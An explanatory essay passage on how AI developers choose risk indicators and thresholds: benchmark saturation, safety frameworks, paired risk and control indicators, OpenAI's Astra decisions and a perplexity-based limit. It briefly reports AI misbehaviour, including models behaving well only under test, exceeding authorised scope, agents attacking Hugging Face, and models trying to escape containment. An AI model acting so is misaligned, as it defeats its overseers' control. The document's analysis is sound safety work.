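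Nobody is likely to have that many trials for biological weapons soon. More common harms are easier to study. A company could randomly assign accounts to one of several safeguards against fraud, then compare each safeguard's effect on refusals with its effect on confirmed fraud. Until such evidence exists, the refusal rate shows only that training changed the model's answers to the benchmark's questions. A developer should still investigate a sudden fall in the rate, because it may reveal a fault.

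### A maintenance routine

Whoever adopts an indicator should decide at the start how often to retest its link to what it stands for. For a benchmark, it is reasonable to retest with every new generation of leading models. The test can be partial. The maintainers who worked with METR covered only 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which was enough to reveal a large gap.

Between full tests, analysts can compare each new result with the indicator's prediction. If the link hasn't changed, a result should fall outside a well-calibrated 95% prediction interval one time in 20. Two independent misses in a row would happen by chance one time in 400, so they are a good reason to bring the next full test forward.

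The second task is to keep some questions hidden. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. The model therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, so there was no sign that access had helped.

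Eight solved problems are too few for a precise comparison, and even sets of 100 questions can reliably show only large differences. If a model scores about 70% on 100 public questions and 100 hidden ones, the difference has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so only a gap of about 13 points would be clear evidence of a leak. The evaluator should divide the questions between the two sets at random, because otherwise the hidden ones may be harder. Hidden questions also need replacing over time, because a company that runs a model on its own computers receives every question put to the model.

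Hiding questions doesn't prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were not clearly more resistant than public ones, although only 4 of their 60 were private. Sooner or later, a harder test will have to replace the old one, and evaluators should run both on the same models before they drop the old one. If the two tests rank the models similarly, a simple formula converts an old score to the new scale:

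new score = new average + (new spread ÷ old spread) × (old score − old average)

Suppose that models average 70% on the old test with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on the new test with a standard deviation of 15 points. An old trigger of 85% is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the new trigger is 40 + 1.5 × 15 = 62.5%. This keeps the trigger equally strict, but someone still has to test directly whether the new test predicts harm. If the tests rank the models differently, they probably measure different things, and the new trigger has to be set from scratch.

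Finally, the condition for retiring an indicator should be written down before any model comes close to the trigger. Otherwise, a developer can discover faults in a test just as its own model is about to fail a safety requirement. The condition might be that the five leading models tie within 5 points of the estimated ceiling, that an audit finds faults in more than 10% of the questions, or that the link among recent models falls below a stated strength. It also has to specify the formulas, since the same benchmark can count as highly or barely saturated depending on how the standard error is calculated.

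The rule must also specify what happens if no replacement is ready. If the trigger lapses, a model that is too capable for the old test will face fewer requirements than a weaker one did. For a severe risk, it is safer to treat the trigger as having fired until a new test shows otherwise. This also gives developers a reason to fund the replacement early.

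## How published safety frameworks select their indicators

Developers can write such rules into a *safety framework*, a public document that states which dangers a company tracks and what it will do when a model becomes too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that, under this promise, companies could define a threshold by a model's abilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model.

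### Limits on compute, capability and risk

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act at 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290. Both thresholds serve only as a first filter, and no one has shown that models become dangerous at either level.

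Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that such a filter can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. Missing harmful models becomes more common as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations can do what once took about 8 × 10²⁵.

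A risk threshold is at the other end of the chain. British nuclear regulators, for example, call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that fixes such a limit in advance is less able to rationalize accepting more risk later. It can also change its safeguards when better ones appear, since the limit doesn't prescribe specific ones. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that can release a model only if the estimate is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. Setting the limit also requires deciding how much harm the benefits of AI justify.

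Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. An analyst decides how much risk is acceptable, models how the risk grows with capability, and finds the capability level at which the risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The company then tests for that level.

In the extortion example, gangs without AI made 10,000 attempts a year and succeeded in 7% of them. If a regulator accepts at most 300 additional successful attacks a year, the success rate can rise to no more than 10%. The capability threshold is then the level of hacking skill at which experts expect 10% of attempts to succeed. But this assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If AI raised it to 18,000, as in the example, there would be 560 additional successful attacks even at a 7% success rate, so a model below the capability threshold could exceed the risk limit.

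The Frontier Model Forum calls capability an indirect proxy for risk but considers it an effective compromise. Capability is closer to harm than compute is, and developers can measure it without the historical data and thorough understanding of failure modes that aviation regulators have. The main drawback is that a capability threshold may not account for how people will use the model. To address this, Meta adopted a variant in which it starts with an outcome it would not tolerate and assesses whether the model could uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

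### What OpenAI tracks and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and *self-improvement*, meaning the acceleration of AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to be included. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure abilities that closely track the danger.

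The measurability criterion keeps OpenAI from adopting meaningless indicators, but it could also leave a serious danger out of the group tracked most closely just because nobody has written a good test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of dangers that need more research, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down.

The severity criterion matters just as much, because what a company tracks can depend on who defines the harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because it didn't fit the criteria. A year later, it published a separate document to meet Californian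 and European rules, which covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Developers must protect a High model before release, and a Critical model during development as well.

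OpenAI measures how much its models help in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new model. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, it could find a 10% gain ten times in a row and never report a large one, even though the tenth model would give 2.6 times as much help as the original tools.

These thresholds are descriptive, but OpenAI also runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. If the company needs more evidence, it can commission red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence, including how well the tests worked, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the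 board oversees the decision.

The framework's main text gives no values for the indicative thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, complains more broadly that the framework includes almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers must look for them in the reports that accompany each model, and that the tests are mixed in quality. An outsider can read the description of High and still be unable to predict which test result would lead OpenAI to apply it.

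One threshold does contain a number. A model is Critical in self-improvement if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would complete about three generations before the indicator was met. A model can also qualify by meeting a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could be met earlier but is described only in words.

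### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since 2023, specified abilities have triggered specified safety measures under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026), the new version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. So a threshold can stay the same while the response it triggers becomes weaker.

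The company also uses its own judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) states that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model may help experts a great deal without enabling anything new. But readers have no score at which Anthropic would have reached the opposite conclusion.

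In November 2026, Anthropic added a trigger for research on AI itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. The trigger is a qualitative description rather than a numerical threshold. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

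As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework likewise describes dangerous abilities in words and calls them critical capability levels. As a safety margin, the company sets a lower alert threshold for its tests, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI has gone further than the others in publishing numbers. As of November 2025, its framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that finds out what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to state something else. Outsiders with access to the same questions could check both limits, and no committee can reinterpret a limit of 1 in 20 after seeing the results.

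Whether a model meets the first limit still depends on which queries xAI asks. Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 carefully disguised requests, a rate of 15%, and fails. If the testers add 600 crude requests and it refuses them all, the rate falls to 3.75% and it passes, although it is no safer. The result is also uncertain when the sample is small. A model that answers 4 of 100 queries meets the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1% to 10%.

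Even a perfect measurement of the answer rate would not show how much harm the answers do. One complete answer about a difficult step in making a weapon may help an attacker more than a hundred answers copied from a textbook. To justify a threshold of 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 5 or 1 in 500, xAI would need evidence of how the answer rate relates to uplift.

The link between MASK and the risk of losing control of a model is even weaker. The test often applies pressure through instructions, for example by asking the model to defend a company's false claim. A model that lies in this situation is dishonest but obedient. A model that ignored its operators might score better, even though disobedience is much of what people fear in a loss of control. A model could also recognise the test and behave honestly only while being tested. The 50% cutoff is also arbitrary, since a dishonesty rate of 49%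 is not meaningfully safer than one of 51%.

### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

xAI's limit on answers measures a safeguard and applies equally to weak and strong models. SaferAI, whose risk model supplied the cyberattack estimates discussed earlier, proposes that companies pair the two kinds of indicator. A KRI tracks how dangerous the model could be. A *key control indicator* (KCI) tracks whether a safeguard works as well as required. When the KRI passes a threshold, the KCI must reach a matching one.

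An acceptable level of risk connects them. If safeguards block a share of the attacks that a model would otherwise enable, then

share to block = 1 − (acceptable extra attacks ÷ extra attacks without safeguards)

The table uses **invented numbers** and assumes that society accepts 20 extra successful attacks a year.

| Hardest hacking task the model can do (KRI) | Extra attacks without safeguards | Share that safeguards must block (KCI) |
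|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 0% |
| 2 hours | 100 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 400 | 95% |
| 40 hours | 2,000 | 99% |

Suppose refusing 95% of queries did block 95% of attacks. A fixed limit of 1 in 20 would then be right for the model that can do 8-hour tasks. It would be stricter than necessary for the weaker models, and for the strongest it would allow 100 extra attacks, five times the acceptable number.

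A pair of capability and safeguard thresholds is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Suppose a model that can do 8-hour tasks is expected to enable 400 extra attacks, so safeguards that block 95% would keep the number at the limit of 20. If the model would enable 1,200 instead, the same safeguards would let through 60, three times the limit. Writing the pair down lets critics see which estimate to dispute.

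OpenAI uses a similar structure. For each safeguard, it chooses a measure of effectiveness and a minimum level the safeguard must reach. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. The required KCI therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

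The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each major risk. The tiers are based on capability, and may also include a model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company plans ahead. Signatories must also leave a safety margin. They choose their own tests and scores, so two companies could comply with very different indicators.

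### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

In 2025, SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores reflect both gaps common to all the companies and differences between them. Most had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

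The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C and xAI a D. No company scored above a D on its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people.

These grades are proxies too. A written promise is easy to grade, but a company can publish a detailed framework and ignore it, or work carefully and publish little. Graders also have to judge how much weight to give each criterion. SaferAI favours numerical limits, so a company could raise its score by publishing a precise threshold like xAI's without any evidence that it predicts harm. The assessments are most useful for finding missing parts of a framework, such as a trigger with no prescribed response, and least useful for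 estimating which company is safest.

### Reasons for preferring descriptions

One reason to define a threshold in words rather than as a benchmark score is that tests become outdated sooner than the dangers they are meant to detect. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that models had largely saturated GPT-3-era benchmarks by the time of GPT-4. Every new model would soon have exceeded a limit of 80% on one of those benchmarks. The ability to help a novice make a weapon will remain a concern whichever test is in use.

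Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI wants its Safety Advisory Group to consider how robust a result is, which an automatic rule based on the score could not take into account. If a company had tied a safeguard to SWE-bench Verified, for example, the faulty questions described earlier would have affected when it acted. Companies that train their models differently may also need different tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that shared standards must accommodate different technical approaches and will inevitably require some judgement.

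These are good reasons to let a company replace a test, but not to leave the current trigger score out of the framework. A company could publish the description, the test it now uses and the score that would normally count, then explain any exception. It could still use its judgement, and readers could see where it had done so. Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of weapons knowledge, because the questions themselves may be hazardous, but a company could still publish the score without the questions.

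Judgement is most likely to fail when a company has a product ready, has competitors close behind, and both runs the test and profits from the release. A committee can then find fault with almost any unwelcome result. Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 show how descriptive thresholds work under such pressure.

### Astra reaches the top threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the preceding few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025.

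"Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than "has reached". OpenAI acted on the possibility that the model was dangerous instead of waiting for proof, which is sensible when missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm. This was easier because the threshold was a description. With a fixed score, a model just below the cutoff would officially have been safe, however uncertain the measurement.

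The prescribed response was much less developed than the trigger. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the document in August.

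OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did in the meantime. For two weeks, it paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. The response also followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so Astra's test results can't explain all of it.

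OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) reports that the company designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The designation led to restrictions on who could use the model's most dangerous abilities, not to a ban. The outcome therefore depended on whether those restrictions worked, which the capability tests did not measure.

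Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability threshold alone could not have produced this decision. The earlier Astra had already crossed the highest cyber threshold and OpenAI had released it, so the threshold, like a saturated benchmark, could no longer distinguish one version from the next.

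The test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra measured the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so in SaferAI's terms it worked as a KCI. Good behaviour was one of the safeguards that would have made a very capable model acceptable, and the model's behaviour didn't meet the required standard. The case is better evidence that OpenAI will act on such a test than that the test predicts harm, because nobody can observe what the model would have done after release.

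OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that relies more on such evidence. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release to customers. Reviewers look at safeguards as well as abilities. OpenAI also tests containment directly by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their restrictions. This test is closer to the target than a refusal rate, though a failed escape is reassuring only if the attacking models tried as hard as a dangerous one would.

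### Perplexity as a shared limit

Each company chooses its own tests, so no one can say whether one company's High equals another's. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI argues for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

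To calculate perplexity, evaluators give a model a text that was not in its training data and record the probability it gives to each *token*, a word or part of a word, before seeing it. Then

log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose that a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The average of the three logarithms is −0.80, so the log-perplexity is 0.80. Perplexity itself is *e*^0.80, or about 2.2, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

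The scores below come from OpenAI's test set of its own code. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual choice. The typical probability is a geometric average, equal to 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 | 44% |
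| OpenAI model that solved open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

In the ransomware chain, perplexity belongs between training compute and benchmark scores, so it is further from the harm than the tests companies already use. It improves on compute by also reflecting better training methods, which let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Unlike benchmarks, it doesn't depend on anyone guessing which abilities to test. This matters because Pachocki's main concern is abilities that nobody has foreseen, and no benchmark exists for those.

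But a score that doesn't depend on a list of dangers can't be used to identify them. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would thus be a decision to stop and investigate at that point, much like a compute threshold. It wouldn't show that models become dangerous there.

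He also concedes that perplexity misses progress made after the initial training. Models that reason step by step before answering are far more capable, but the reasoning doesn't lower their perplexity. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two as nearly equal, and would give developers a reason to focus on later training, which it doesn't count.

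Comparisons between companies are harder still, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 125 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.64. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 80 for both, so they predict the passage equally well. Yet only the second would appear to have dropped below Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested reporting scores that way.

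Microsoft's score of 0.82 is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test set and divided text in the same way. A shared measurement is therefore possible, but OpenAI had to give permission. The Greek outlet Infocom cites a TechCrunch report that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. A public test set would solve that problem, but only until its text leaked into training data.

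Differences in training also weaken the link between perplexity and ability. A model trained mostly on code should predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable one trained mostly on books. Patel and colleagues found that even loss on ordinary web text poorly predicted how open models ranked on difficult tests. Perplexity may still track progress well within one company's series of models, but the models' release dates would also track it well.

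Limits set at equal intervals of log-perplexity could also allow ever larger jumps in ability between them. Some tokens are impossible to predict from what comes before, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and Pachocki expects small gains near that floor to bring larger leaps in ability. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove 40%. If it were 0.40, the same falls would remove 10% and 13%.

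The proposal pairs the measure of danger with a measure of control. Altman and Brockman want the decision to allow models past the first limit to depend mainly on *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, the KCI will become harder to meet just when the KRI shows that it is needed.

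OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet give a number for either the perplexity limit or the safety milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Reuters reported, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), that he didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal when it appeared. Microsoft has since published a score and endorsed OpenAI's openness, but a company can report its perplexity without promising to stop at any particular value.
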